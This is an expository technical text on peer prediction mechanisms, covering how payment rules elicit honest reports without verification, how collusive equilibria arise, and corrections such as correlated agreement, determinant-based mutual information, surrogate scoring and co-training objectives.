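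The same holds for any strictly proper score, because an honest peer's report serves as the observed outcome. Honesty is therefore a strict equilibrium, meaning that anyone who deviates alone does worse, provided that different observations lead to different forecasts. Miller and colleagues show that this condition fails only by coincidence, for very particular priors.

In the example with the hidden label, the mechanism turns a "yes" into a 68% forecast that a peer will say "yes", and a "no" into a 32% forecast. Under the quadratic score, a reporter earns 0.795 if the answers match and 0.075 if they don't. Two honest reporters earn 0.565 each on average, while a reporter who lies when their peer is honest averages 0.306. Because the two answers are equally common here, the mechanism only rescales and shifts the payments of output agreement. Two reporters who always say "yes" therefore match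 every time and earn 0.795 each.

Miller and colleagues also consider reporters for whom looking takes effort. Someone who guesses while her peer is honest earns 0.435, so looking raises her earnings by 0.13. If she needs at least 0.20 to make up for the effort, the payer can make looking worthwhile by doubling all payments. But this also raises the advantage of both reporters always saying "yes" from 0.23 to 0.46, and they avoid the effort of looking as well.

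### Why one constant answer always pays more

The problem would remain under a different proper score. In *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*, Jurca and Faltings (2014) cite their earlier result that, with two possible answers and one peer, any payment scheme that makes honesty an equilibrium also has a dishonest equilibrium that pays more.

The convex curves that explain proper scores also explain this result. On a graph of a reporter's expected payment against the probability that her peer will say "yes", each of her two possible reports gives a straight line. Taking the better report at each point gives a convex curve with a bend. When everyone is honest, the probability is strictly between 0 and 1, and in the example it is 0.32 or 0.68, depending on what she saw. When everyone always gives the same answer, she is at an end of the curve, the left end for "no" and the right end for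 "yes".

If a convex curve bends between the two inner points, their average height is below the matching average of the two ends. Honest reporters therefore earn less than a weighted average of what the two constant answers pay, so at least one constant answer must pay more than honesty, though the other may pay less. In the product example under the logarithmic score, honesty pays −0.63 on average, always saying "good" pays −0.34, and always saying "bad" pays −0.77.

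### All the equilibria with two answers

Reporters can also randomise, rather than answer honestly or always give the same answer. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) classifies every equilibrium of the mechanism for two possible answers, assuming that seeing an answer makes a reporter think others are more likely to have seen it too. The mechanism always has between seven and nine equilibria, and in each one all reporters use the same strategy.

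The strategies depend on the break-even point, which is the chance that a peer says "yes" at which both reports have the same expected payment. In the hidden-label example under the quadratic score, the break-even point is 50%, and all nine equilibria exist.

| What both reporters do | Number of equilibria | Agreement | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always give the same fixed answer | 2 | 100% | 0.795 |
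| Report what they saw, or always report the opposite | 2 | 68% | 0.565 |
| Report one observation faithfully and the other only 74% of the time, or do this with the answers swapped | 4 | 63% | 0.530 |
| Toss a fair coin | 1 | 50% | 0.435 |

Apart from the two constant answers, no equilibrium here pays more than honesty, but with some other priors one does. In an example from Kong and colleagues, a restaurant satisfies a fixed share of its customers, and that share is equally likely to be anything from 40% to 80%. Under the quadratic score, honest customers earn 0.521 on average. In another equilibrium, satisfied customers tell the truth, but dissatisfied ones claim to be satisfied 6% of the time. This pays 0.532, so customers would earn more by agreeing to exaggerate a little.

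Kong and colleagues show that the payer can correct this by choosing a proper score that suits the prior. One of their payment tables, applied to the restaurant, pays 1 when both customers say "dissatisfied", 0.68 when both say "satisfied", and nothing when they differ. The higher payment for the rarer answer removes the gain from exaggerating. Honest customers now earn 0.428, compared with 0.426 in the best other non-constant equilibrium, a difference they would hardly notice.

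The constant answers still pay far more, since customers who always say "dissatisfied" earn 1. Kong and colleagues therefore add a fine that a reporter pays whenever all the *other* reporters give the same answer. She can't affect her own fine, so it doesn't change which report is best for her. The equilibria stay the same, but their payoffs change.

Suppose eleven people answer the hidden-label question and the fine is 0.30. If everyone always says "yes", each person pays the fine every time and keeps 0.495. If everyone is honest, the other ten all agree about 11% of the time, so the fine costs about 0.03 on average and leaves 0.533, which is more than a constant answer earns. With only two reporters the fine would be useless, because each would be judged against just one other answer, which always counts as unanimous. Kong and colleagues calculate that 30 reporters are enough even for a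 fairly unfavourable prior, in which the share of people who see "yes" lies anywhere between 50% and 90%.

Even so, honesty only ties for the highest payment in the hidden-label example. Reporters who all swap "yes" and "no" earn exactly as much as honest ones. Kong and colleagues prove that no choice of score can distinguish honest reporting from swapping when both answers are equally likely. When one answer is more common, the payer can use this to pay honest reporters strictly more.

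### Rewarding near-agreement

Even an excellent product occasionally disappoints someone, so honest reviews should rarely be unanimous. Jurca and Faltings use this to discourage constant answers. They compare each report with several others and pay most when it matches all but one of them. No simple formula gives suitable payments, so a computer searches for amounts that keep honest reporting an equilibrium and make collusion less attractive.

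In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) built two such rules around a Halloween story. Children visit a house that is equally likely to be one of two types. At one type, 20% of the sweets are M&M's, and at the other, 70% are. The rest are gummy bears. Each child secretly receives one sweet and then tells a clown which kind it was.

One of their rules for four players pays a child who says "M&M's" \$1.50 if exactly two of the other three say the same, but only \$0.15 if all three do. Either constant answer pays \$0.15, while honesty pays \$0.50 on average. Under the other rule, the constant answers are not equilibria. If everyone says "M&M's", each player gets \$0.80 and could get \$0.90 by switching. But the rule creates a new equilibrium in which three players always say "M&M's" and the fourth always says "gummy bears", whatever they received, so the clown still learns nothing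 about the house. The three earn \$1.50 each and the fourth earns \$0.90, about the same as under honesty.

### What people do when paid this way

Gao and colleagues tested these rules, and two others that used a single peer, on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Nearly 2,000 people took part after passing a quiz on the instructions. They played in groups of three or four for 20 or 30 rounds. Players couldn't talk but could see a summary of what the others in their group had claimed in earlier rounds. Each player received \$1.00 plus their average payment per round.

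Players in a fifth group each played alone for a flat \$0.90. The researchers inferred strategies from the sweets players received and the claims they made, using a statistical model that let players change strategy during the game. A simpler check of whether players' claims matched an equilibrium gave almost identical results.

| Payment rule | Constant answers pay | Honesty pays | Games ending with a constant answer | Games ending with honesty |
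|---|---|---|---|---|
| One peer, unequal rewards | \$1.50 or \$1.20 | \$0.91 | about 46% on "M&M's" | 5% or fewer |
| One peer, equal rewards | \$1.50 | \$0.98 | 36% on "gummy bears" | under 4% |
| Three peers, constant answers not an equilibrium | \$0.80 | \$0.90 | not applicable | none |
| Three peers, constant answers pay little | \$0.15 | \$0.50 | under 2% | none |

Under the first rule, the share of games in which everyone said "M&M's" rose from 8% at the start to about 46% at the end. The second rule rewarded the two constant answers equally, which was meant to make it harder for players to settle on one. Many still settled on "gummy bears", the slightly more common sweet, and some said afterwards that this was why they chose it.

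The rules with three peers discouraged constant answers, but they didn't make groups honest. Under the third rule, more than half the players used a strategy close to tossing a coin, perhaps because they couldn't work out what the complicated table rewarded. With flat pay, two thirds of the players were honest in every round.

The comparison with flat pay is hard to interpret because the players who received it also had no partners to watch or coordinate with. They also had nothing to gain by lying, since their fee was fixed and reporting a sweet took no effort. Gao and colleagues point out that results might differ when honest reporting takes effort, and that playing repeatedly with the same people may encourage coordination. Kong and colleagues add that nobody told the players that honesty was an equilibrium, though a real surveyor would have good reason to tell them.

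Other evidence is more favourable. Garcin and Faltings (2014), in *Swissnoise*, ran online polls and found that peer prediction could perform about as well as prediction markets, where people trade on the answer. Gao and colleagues also cite a survey in which more psychologists admitted to questionable research practices when honesty was encouraged with the Bayesian truth serum, a scheme that also asks for forecasts of other people's answers. People taking a one-off anonymous survey have little chance to learn what the others are doing. In the Halloween experiment, small groups had twenty rounds to learn this, and constant answers spread whenever they paid well. The experiment is strong evidence against relying on honesty in repeated work with fixed partners, but much weaker evidence about single surveys.

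### What a single question cannot reveal

Any payment rule that depends only on the answers to one question has an uninformative equilibrium, in which people's answers don't depend on what they saw. If everyone else ignores what they saw, a reporter's own observation tells her nothing about their answers, so she has no reason to use it either. Everyone then chooses an answer without using their observation, and Nash's theorem guarantees that a game with finitely many players and answers has an equilibrium, although it may involve randomising. The payer can influence how much people earn in this equilibrium but cannot remove it.

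The payer is worse off if she doesn't know the prior. Two reporters who have agreed to say "yes" give the same answers as two honest reporters would to a question whose answer is obviously "yes". She sees only their answers, so she must pay both pairs the same. If she pays less for unanimity, honest reporters lose money whenever a question is easy.

Reporters can also guarantee agreement without giving the same answer to every question. For example, they could agree to say "yes" when the question has an even number of words and "no" otherwise. Their answers would then match every time, just as they would if both reporters knew the label. To tell them apart from well-informed reporters, the payer needs more than their answers to that question, such as a few verified labels or a comparison with their answers to other questions.

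A similar problem arises when reporters all swap their answers in the same way. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016) prove in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* that, for any scheme that does not depend on the prior and any way of relabelling the answers, there is some setting where reporters who all relabel earn at least as much as honest ones.

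In one town, 60% of people see "yes". A second town is its mirror image, with 60% seeing "no". Honest answers from either town look exactly like swapped answers from the other, so they earn the same. If honesty pays more than swapping in the first town, it therefore pays less in the second.

Kong and Schoenebeck consider such swaps unnatural and risky because everyone has to coordinate on the same relabelling. Constant answers need much less coordination, and many of the Halloween players settled on one without talking to each other.

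## Correcting payments for agreement expected by chance

In 2013, Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed a way to stop reporters from earning money by giving the same answer to every question. The payer rewards agreement on the same question and deducts agreement across different questions, where a match can't reflect anything the reporters saw.

Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, describe a version that works with two reporters and three similar questions:

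1. Both reporters answer all the questions without knowing how the payer will use each one.
2. The payer picks a question at random and pays each reporter 1 if their answers to it match.
3. The payer takes one reporter's answer to another question and her peer's answer to the remaining one, and deducts 1 if these match.

In the example with the hidden label, honest reporters give matching answers to the same question 68% of the time and to different questions 50% of the time, so each earns 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18 on average. Reporters who always say "yes" match in both cases, so they earn 1 − 1 = 0.

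No pair of strategies can earn more than 0.18. To see why, we can take the chance of each pair of observations on the same question and subtract its chance on different questions, which is 0.25 for every pair here.

| | Peer saw "yes" | Peer saw "no" |
|---|---|---|
| She saw "yes" | 0.34 − 0.25 = +0.09 | 0.16 − 0.25 = −0.09 |
| She saw "no" | 0.16 − 0.25 = −0.09 | 0.34 − 0.25 = +0.09 |

The expected payment is the sum of the entries for which the two answers match. When both reporters are honest, their answers match only in the two positive entries. A reporter who always says "yes" matches her peer in whole columns of the table. Each column adds up to zero, so she earns nothing on average, even if her peer is honest.

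The correction also makes it easier to pay for effort. Under peer prediction, doubling the payments to cover the effort of looking also doubled the advantage of constant answers. With the correction, a reporter who doesn't look earns zero however much the payments are scaled up. If looking takes effort she values at 0.20, the payer can multiply all payments by 1.2, so that she earns 0.216 for honesty. But she gains nothing by looking if her peer doesn't look, so it is still an equilibrium for neither to look, although this now pays less than honesty.

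### More than two answers

With more than two answers, the payment may reward reporters for blurring distinctions. Suppose they label photographs, of which each reporter sees 30% as apes, 30% as monkeys and 40% as leopards. When one sees an ape, the other sees an ape half the time, a monkey 40% of the time and a leopard 10% of the time. Monkeys work the same way, with the names exchanged. The table of differences is then:

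| | Peer: ape | Peer: monkey | Peer: leopard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ape | +0.06 | +0.03 | −0.09 |
| Monkey | +0.03 | +0.06 | −0.09 |
| Leopard | −0.09 | −0.09 | +0.18 |

Honest reporters earn the sum of the diagonal, 0.30. If both reporters instead say "ape" whenever they see an ape or a monkey, they also collect the two entries of 0.03 and earn 0.36.

Shnayder and colleagues prove that paying only for exact matches is safe if a person who settles on one answer should then think every other answer less likely from their peer. They checked this condition on 325,523 grades that students gave one another in 17 online courses, covering 104 grading questions. It held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none of the questions with more than three. The condition can fail because someone who thinks an essay deserves two points out of five has reason to expect a peer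 to give it two or three.

Their remedy, the correlated agreement mechanism, counts two answers as matching whenever their entry in the table is positive. If one reporter answers "ape" and the other "monkey", the answers now match, both on the same question and in the deduction across different questions. Honest reporters earn the sum of the positive entries on average, which is 0.36 in the example, and no pair of strategies can earn more.

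Shnayder and colleagues call a mechanism informed-truthful if honesty earns at least as much as any other pair of strategies, and strictly more than any pair in which someone ignores what she saw. Correlated agreement has this property for every table, but it doesn't always make honesty strictly better than blurring categories together. Reporters who call every ape and monkey an "ape" still earn 0.36, the same as if they had told the two apart.

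For the photographs, changing the payments for pairs of answers can't remove that tie without creating another problem. If two "ape" answers pay more than an "ape" and a "monkey", both reporters gain by saying "ape" for either animal. If they don't, one reporter can swap the two names without losing anything. This argument treats apes and monkeys symmetrically, but Shnayder and colleagues prove the result for any payments, even when the payer knows the whole table. In the course data, about half the questions had no answers that correlated agreement treats as interchangeable.

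The payer needs to know only which entries are positive. If she doesn't, she can split the questions into two halves, estimate the signs from each half and use them to pay for answers in the other half. Reporters can influence the estimates but gain little by doing so, because no combination of signs and strategies pays more than honest answers with the correct signs. With $n$ possible answers, the number of questions needed to limit any remaining gain from lying to less than $\epsilon$ grows in proportion to $n^3/\epsilon^2$.

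### Paying for mutual information

The positive entries in the table measure how far the two reporters' answers are from being independent. Kong and Schoenebeck generalise this to a family of measures called $f$-mutual information:

$$I_f(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\, f\!\left(\frac{p(x)\,p(y)}{p(x,y)}\right),$$

where $f$ is a convex function with $f(1) = 0$. Choosing $f(t) = -\ln t$ gives ordinary mutual information, which is about 0.07 in the hidden-label example. Choosing $f(t) = |t - 1|$ adds up the sizes of all the entries in the table of differences, which gives 0.36. Positive and negative entries balance, so this is always twice what honest reporters earn under correlated agreement.

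These measures share a property called information monotonicity. If a reporter turns what she saw, $X$, into a report $X'$ without learning anything more about what her peer saw, then $I_f(X';Y) \le I_f(X;Y)$. The proof breaks her strategy into two steps:

- **Splitting.** She may choose at random among several reports after seeing $x$. This divides $p(x,y)$ and $p(x)p(y)$ in the same proportions, so the ratio inside $f$ doesn't change and neither does the total.
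- **Merging.** She may give the same report after seeing different things. This adds the corresponding probabilities together, so the new ratio is a weighted average of the old ones. Because $f$ is convex, its value at an average is at most the average of its values, and the total can't rise.

A scheme that pays each reporter the $f$-mutual information between the two sets of answers is dominantly truthful, meaning that honesty is best for a reporter whatever her peer does. Any strategy she uses only processes what she saw, and processing cannot increase the mutual information. If she always gives the same answer, $p(x,y)$ equals $p(x)p(y)$, so the ratio between them is always 1 and the payment is $f(1) = 0$.

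But the payer has to estimate this from a limited number of answers, and the obvious estimate is biased. Suppose two reporters answer two questions each, and the payer computes the ordinary mutual information of the answers she receives. If each reporter says "yes" once and "no" once, their answers appear perfectly related and they earn 0.69. If either gives the same answer twice, they earn nothing. Reporters who toss coins average 0.17, while honest ones in the hidden-label example average 0.20. The true values are 0 and 0.07, so chance accounts for most of what honest reporters earn. More questions reduce the bias, but no estimator that uses a fixed number of questions can remove it for ordinary mutual information.

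### Determinants and two batches of questions

Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, avoids the bias with a different measure. It uses the determinant of the table of joint probabilities, which for two answers is the product of the diagonal entries minus the product of the other two:

$$\det\begin{pmatrix}0.34 & 0.16\\ 0.16 & 0.34\end{pmatrix} = 0.34^2 - 0.16^2 = 0.09.$$

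If one reporter always says "yes" while the other is honest, the table has 0.5 and 0.5 in one row and zeros in the other, so its determinant is 0.

Suppose a reporter says "yes" with probability $a$ after seeing "yes" and with probability $b$ after seeing "no". Her strategy multiplies the determinant by $a - b$, which is 1 if she reports honestly, 0 if her report doesn't depend on what she saw, and −1 if she always swaps the answers. With more possible answers, the multiplier is the determinant of her table of reporting probabilities. This also lies between −1 and 1, so no strategy can increase the determinant's absolute value. The payer uses the square of the determinant so that the sign doesn't matter.

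The square has an unbiased estimate from a few questions:

1. Divide the questions into two batches, each with at least as many questions as there are possible answers.
2. For each batch, make a table counting how often each pair of answers occurred.
3. Multiply the determinants of the two tables and pay the result.

With two answers and two questions per batch, a batch's determinant is 0 if either reporter repeated an answer. Otherwise it is 1 if their answers matched on both questions and −1 if they differed on both. For honest reporters in the example it averages

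$$\tfrac12\,(0.68^2 - 0.32^2) = 0.18,$$

which is twice the true determinant. The batches are independent, so the average product is $0.18^2 = 0.0324$, or four times the true square. The factor of four depends only on the sizes of the batches. Squaring the determinant of a single batch would turn every −1 into a 1 and bring back the bias, with honest reporters averaging 0.28 and coin-tossers 0.25.

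This method needs four questions if each has two possible answers, and ten if the answers are five-star ratings. The payer doesn't need to know whether the reporters tend to agree or disagree. For example, two diners with opposite tastes produce a negative determinant on average in each batch, so the product of the two determinants is still positive on average.

The determinant misses some relationships when there are more than two answers. Kong (2026), in *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality*, gives an example with three possible answers, here called A, B and C. Over 18 questions, each pair of answers occurs this many times on average:

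| | Peer: A | Peer: B | Peer: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporter: A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Reporter: B | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Reporter: C | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The answers are related, and honest reporters would earn 0.11 under correlated agreement. But under the payment based on the determinant, they earn no more than reporters who always give the same answer, because the last row of the matrix is the average of the other two, which makes the determinant zero.

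### How few questions are enough

With only four questions, the determinant payment is also very noisy. Honest reporters in the hidden-label example receive nothing 92% of the time. Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction*, reduce the noise by averaging over every way of dividing the questions into batches. They multiply the squared determinant by 16, so that it can be at most 1, and obtain this rule for two answers and four questions:

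| Answers to the four questions | Payment |
|---|---|
| Both "yes" twice and both "no" twice | 8/3 |
| Opposite answers every time, twice in each direction | 8/3 |
| Each of the four possible pairs once | −4/3 |
| Anything else | 0 |

Honest reporters still average 0.13 on this scale, but the standard deviation of the payment falls from 1.12 to 0.84.

Aznag and colleagues require that altering one's answers never raises one's average payment, whatever the joint probabilities are, and that independent answers earn zero on average. They also prove that four questions are the minimum, because with three or fewer, only a payment that is always zero on average meets both requirements.

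With two possible answers, the expected payment from $k$ questions is a polynomial of degree at most $k$ in the joint probabilities, since each question contributes one factor. The payment must be zero when the answers are independent, which is exactly when the determinant is zero, so the determinant must be a factor of the polynomial. The payment also can't be negative, because a reporter could always get zero by ignoring what she saw. If the determinant appeared only once as a factor, the payment would change sign with it, so the determinant must appear squared. Its square has degree four, so at least four questions are needed.

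With four or five questions that each have two possible answers, the squared determinant is therefore the only possible payment, apart from its scale. With six questions, other payments are possible, including one that is somewhat higher when a reporter uses one answer more often than the other. Kong extends the lower bound to $n$ possible answers, where $2n$ questions are necessary and sufficient. If one reporter rates on a five-star scale and her peer says only "yes" or "no", no finite number of questions allows a nonzero expected payment to the reporter with five options.

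Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment needs only three questions because they assume that the reporters' observations are positively related. If the reporters had opposite tastes, they would lose money by reporting honestly. For many practical questions, the payer can safely assume that people tend to agree, which makes the simpler payment more attractive.

Another way to avoid these limits is to let the number of questions vary. Aznag and colleagues use any proper scoring rule to pay a reporter for how much her answer improves a prediction of her peer's answer. For the quadratic score, the payer keeps asking questions until the reporter repeats her first answer. The payer then pays 1 if the peer gave the same answer to the first and last questions, and deducts 1 if the peer's first two answers matched. With two possible answers, this takes three questions on average, and honest reporters in the example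 earn 0.065. Unlike the determinant, this payment detects every relationship between the reporter's and the peer's answers.

A faster version needs only three questions on average however many answers there are, but its payment grows with the number of questions. A reporter can exploit this by avoiding her first answer for as long as she is willing to keep answering questions.

Payers with plenty of questions can choose among the measures by how strongly each rewards effort. Kong (2021), in *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks*, measures how informative a pair of reporters is by the volume of all the joint tables they could produce by degrading their answers. Weighting the tables differently gives different payments, including the squared determinant. The payment that best encourages effort is a fixed sum for answers at least as informative as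 some threshold. Determining exactly whether reporters have reached that threshold would take an unlimited number of questions, but Kong constructs payments that need only finitely many and approximate the fixed-sum payment as closely as the payer likes.

### Baselines from predictions and error rates

With a single question, the payer can't compare answers across questions, but she can ask respondents what they expect others to say. In the Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, each respondent gives her own answer and predicts what share of people will give each answer. Her answer then earns

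$$\ln\frac{\text{share of respondents who gave it}}{\text{average predicted share}},$$

where the average is a geometric mean. An answer pays well if it is more common than people predicted. The payer also deducts a multiple of the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the actual shares to the respondent's prediction, which makes an honest prediction best.

Suppose a large crowd answers the hidden-label question and the label is "yes". Then 80% see "yes" and predict that 68% will answer "yes", while the other 20% predict 32%. The geometric mean of the predictions is 58% for "yes" and 37% for "no". Answering "yes" therefore earns $\ln(0.80/0.58) = 0.31$, and answering "no" earns $\ln(0.20/0.37) = -0.62$. Someone who saw "yes" thinks the label is 80% likely to be "yes", so she expects 0.13 from answering "yes" and −0.43 from answering "no".

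If everyone says "yes" and predicts that everyone will, each answer earns $\ln 1 = 0$ and the deduction is also zero. Honest respondents do better only if the payer keeps the deduction small. In this example, the deduction for their predictions averages 0.13 when the multiple is one, which exactly cancels what their answers earned.

Prelec's scheme relies on infinitely many respondents. Later schemes work with small groups, but most still ask for predictions, and Shnayder and colleagues doubt that this is practical because people are bad at reasoning about probabilities. But the survey of psychologists' research practices suggests that Prelec's truth serum can work.

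Surrogate scoring rules, which Yang Liu, Juntao Wang and Yiling Chen developed, correct for the peer's mistakes. Let $a$ be the chance that the peer says "no" when the label is "yes", and $b$ the chance that she says "yes" when it is "no". Let $s(x; \cdot)$ be the score that the payer would give the report $x$ if she could see the label. When the peer says "yes", she pays

$$\frac{(1-b)\,s(x;\text{yes}) - a\,s(x;\text{no})}{1 - a - b},$$

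and when the peer says "no" she uses the same formula with the labels exchanged and $a$ and $b$ exchanged. Averaged over the peer's mistakes, this equals the score against the true label. In the example both error rates are 0.2, and if a correct answer is worth 1, the reporter receives 1.33 when the answers match and −0.33 when they don't. Honesty earns 0.80 on average, which is exactly the chance that she is right. Always saying "yes" while the peer is honest earns 0.50, as it would if the payer could check the label. (The score can also be a proper score for a probability.)

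The payer must estimate the error rates from agreement over many questions. If she knows that both reporters make each kind of mistake equally often, an agreement rate of 68% implies an error rate of either 20% or 80%. To choose between them, she has to assume that people are usually right. If the peer says "yes" every time, $a$ is 0 and $b$ is 1, so the denominator is zero and the payer can't use that peer. Kong notes that an earlier mechanism by Liu and Chen, which also drew on methods for learning from noisy data, needed many questions and some prior knowledge.

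### Swapped answers, shared cues and unlike questions

Correcting for chance removes the reward for constant answers, but not for every kind of coordination. The table gives average payments in the hidden-label example. In the last row, both reporters follow the same cue, such as whether the question has an even number of words. The cue is unrelated to the label and gives "yes" half the time.

| What the reporters do | Same minus different questions | Mutual information | 16 × squared determinant |
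|---|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Both always say "yes" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both swap "yes" and "no" | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Only one swaps | −0.18 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Both follow the same cue | 0.50 | 0.69 | 1.00 |

If everyone swaps the answers, they earn as much as honest reporters under all three payments. This is the permutation strategy, which no scheme can rule out without some information about the prior. Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment penalises a reporter who swaps alone, because it relies on the assumption that honest answers tend to agree. Mutual information and the determinant don't penalise her, because anyone who knows how she swapped the answers can still recover everything she saw. In practice a lone swapper gains nothing, and Shnayder and colleagues consider such strategies an unlikely concern.

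Reporters who see the questions in the same order can earn more by following a shared pattern than by answering honestly. The guarantees for the determinant payment assume that a reporter treats every question in the same way. Frongillo (2026), in *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism*, considers a reporter who can look at all the questions before answering, as a student with a pile of essays to grade might do. Honesty is still a best response to honest peers. But two reporters who both answer "high, low, high, low" without reading anything earn 1 from the product of the two batches, while honest reporters average only 0.25, even if their observations always match.

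Giving each reporter the questions in a separate random order fixes this, because the two patterns then match only by chance and earn nothing on average. Shuffling doesn't solve another problem that Frongillo mentions. If impressions vary continuously and reporters have to round them to a few grades, honest rounding is generally no longer the best response under the determinant payment.

Shuffling doesn't help against a cue in the question itself either. Reporters who answer according to the number of words in the question always agree on the same question, but their answers to different questions match only half the time. They therefore earn 0.50 under Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment, nearly three times as much as honest reporters. The payments reward the relationship between reporters' answers, which the cue strengthens. The Bayesian truth serum does better, since respondents who share a cue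 can predict one another's answers perfectly and so earn nothing. But honest respondents also earn nothing when the answer is obvious to everyone.

Alice Gao, James Wright and Kevin Leyton-Brown raised this problem in 2016 and suggested checking some answers against the truth. They argued that a payer who does this may be better off without peer prediction. Suppose the payer checks a share $q$ of the questions, pays 1 for each correct answer on those, and uses Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment on the rest. If the peer follows the cue, a reporter who looks earns $0.8q$ per question on average. The unchecked questions add nothing to this average because the reporter's honest answers are unrelated to the peer's. Following the cue earns $0.5q + 0.5(1-q) = 0.5$, so the payer would have to check more than 62.5% of the questions for looking to earn more.

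If she pays a flat fee for the unchecked questions instead, looking earns $0.8q$ on top of the fee and the cue earns $0.5q$. Looking then pays better at any rate of checking for which the difference of $0.3q$ covers the effort. A payer who can verify even a modest share of the answers therefore has good reason to use the simpler scheme.

A cue can also arise by accident if the questions are not alike. All the payments that compare answers across questions rely on reporters having no reason, before reading the questions, to expect different answers to different ones. Suppose half the questions ask whether a luxury hotel is comfortable and half ask the same about a hostel. Reporters can answer "yes" for every hotel and "no" for every hostel without visiting any, and they will earn 0.50. The payer can prevent this by taking the baseline only from questions of the same type, but she has to recognise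 every distinction that the reporters might use.

There is little evidence about how people respond to these corrected payments. The course data show which conditions hold among real graders, but the students weren't paid this way for their grading, and Shnayder and colleagues had to assume that they graded roughly honestly. Experiments with uncorrected payments have given mixed results on how readily people coordinate. Constant answers spread in the Halloween game, but didn't appear to be a problem in another study from 2014 that Shnayder and colleagues cite. That study offered many possible answers, which makes it harder to settle on one. In simulations of reporters who gradually learn which strategies pay, honesty was much more stable when it paid more than the alternatives. This supports correcting for chance, but such simulations can't show how often people would look for a shared cue,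 or how quickly they would find one.

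## Scoring a joint model of two sources with and without its constraint

A payer can also compare forecasts instead of yes/no answers, and the forecasters can be computer programs. Co-training, which Avrim Blum and Tom Mitchell proposed in 1998, means learning to predict a label from two sources of information about the same case, without seeing the label. In the startup example, an investor would learn to forecast success from the companies' features and the survey of amateur investors.

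Suppose the investor trains one predictor on the features and another on the survey, and scores them on how well they agree. Two predictors that always forecast a 100% chance of success would agree perfectly but be useless. Kong and Schoenebeck call this the "naive agreement" issue. *Water from Two Rocks* develops two objectives that avoid it: one scores a joint model of the two sources and works only under the conditional sum-to-one constraint, while the other compares the predictors' outputs and doesn't need the constraint.

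### Predicting one source from the other

The first objective has two parts to learn. The predictor $h_A$ turns an observation $x_A$ from source A into a probability for each label. The second part, $v_B$, gives the probability of an observation $x_B$ from source B under each label. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives their dot product,

$$h_A(x_A)\cdot v_B(x_B) = \sum_y h_A(x_A)_y\, v_B(x_B)_y,$$

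which is the model's probability of seeing $x_B$ in a case where source A showed $x_A$. The investor already has both observations, so she can score this immediately. The objective is the average logarithm of the dot product over all cases.

In the hidden-label example, where each source is right 80% of the time, the true $h_A$ is (0.8, 0.2) when source A shows "yes", and the true $v_B$ is (0.8, 0.2) for "yes" and (0.2, 0.8) for "no". The dot products are 0.68 for "yes" and 0.32 for "no", and the true model scores −0.627 on average.

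Kong and Schoenebeck prove that no model scores higher under two assumptions. The sources must be independent given the label, and $v_B$ must satisfy the conditional sum-to-one constraint, so its entries for each label add up to one. For a fixed $x_A$, adding up the dot products gives

$$\sum_{x_B} h_A(x_A)\cdot v_B(x_B) = \sum_y h_A(x_A)_y \sum_{x_B} v_B(x_B)_y = \sum_y h_A(x_A)_y = 1.$$

The dot products are therefore a normalised forecast of what source B will show. Since the logarithmic score is proper, no forecast does better on average than the true probabilities of $x_B$ given $x_A$. The true model produces exactly these, because the sources are independent given the label:

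$$\sum_y P(y \mid x_A)\,P(x_B \mid y) = P(x_B \mid x_A).$$

The maximum is $-H(X_B \mid X_A)$, where $H(X_B \mid X_A)$ is the average entropy of source B once source A is known. (Kong and Schoenebeck leave out the minus sign.)

With the constraint in place, ignoring source A lowers the score. If $h_A$ gives a constant forecast, the model's forecast for source B is also constant. The best constant forecast is 50%, which scores −0.693. The true model scores 0.066 higher, and this difference is the mutual information between the two sources.

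### A model that predicts everything at once

Suppose the investor drops the constraint and requires only that each entry of $v_B$ lies between 0 and 1. If every entry is 1, the dot product is the sum of the entries of $h_A$, which is 1. Its logarithm is 0, the highest possible score. Kong and Schoenebeck pair this $v_B$ with a predictor that always puts 100% on the first label, and note that the true model then no longer maximises the score. In the example, this uninformative model scores 0, while the true model scores −0.627.

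The error is in $v_B$, which assigns probability 1 to both a good survey result and a bad one. Once $v_B$ is all ones, every predictor scores 0, so training does not favour any forecast over another. Putting a softmax on $h_A$ would not help, because the predictor's probabilities always add up to one.

Training can also improve the score without reaching this extreme. Multiplying the true $v_B$ by 1.25 brings its largest entries to 1 and raises the average score from −0.627 to −0.404 without improving the forecasts.

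### The same model under other proper scores

Kong and Schoenebeck extend the theorem to every proper score. Under the constraint, the dot products form a forecast of source B, and any proper score gives the true forecast the highest average. Kong and Schoenebeck impose the constraint for every score, but the example shows that it is less necessary for some scores than for others.

| Score applied to the forecast of source B | True model | $v_B$ all ones |
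|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | −0.627 | 0 |
| Quadratic | 0.565 | 0 |
| Spherical | 0.752 | 0.707 |
| Logarithmic with a charge for the total | −0.627 | −1.000 |

Under the quadratic score, the true model is best even among models that break the constraint. The constraint then also holds at every maximum in this example. To reach the maximum, the dot products must equal the true probabilities, which add up to one whether source A shows "yes" or "no". If $S_{\text{yes}}$ and $S_{\text{no}}$ are the totals of $v_B$ for the two labels, both forecasts from source A must therefore satisfy

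$$h_{\text{yes}} S_{\text{yes}} + h_{\text{no}} S_{\text{no}} = 1.$$

The two forecasts differ, so this is possible only if both totals are 1. The logarithmic score with a penalty on the total works the same way.

The spherical score recovers only the proportions of the forecast for source B, which can distort the forecast of the label. Suppose we halve all the entries of $v_B$ for the label "no". A predictor that gives "yes" a probability of 67% or 11%, depending on what source A shows, then scores the same as one that correctly gives 80% or 20%.

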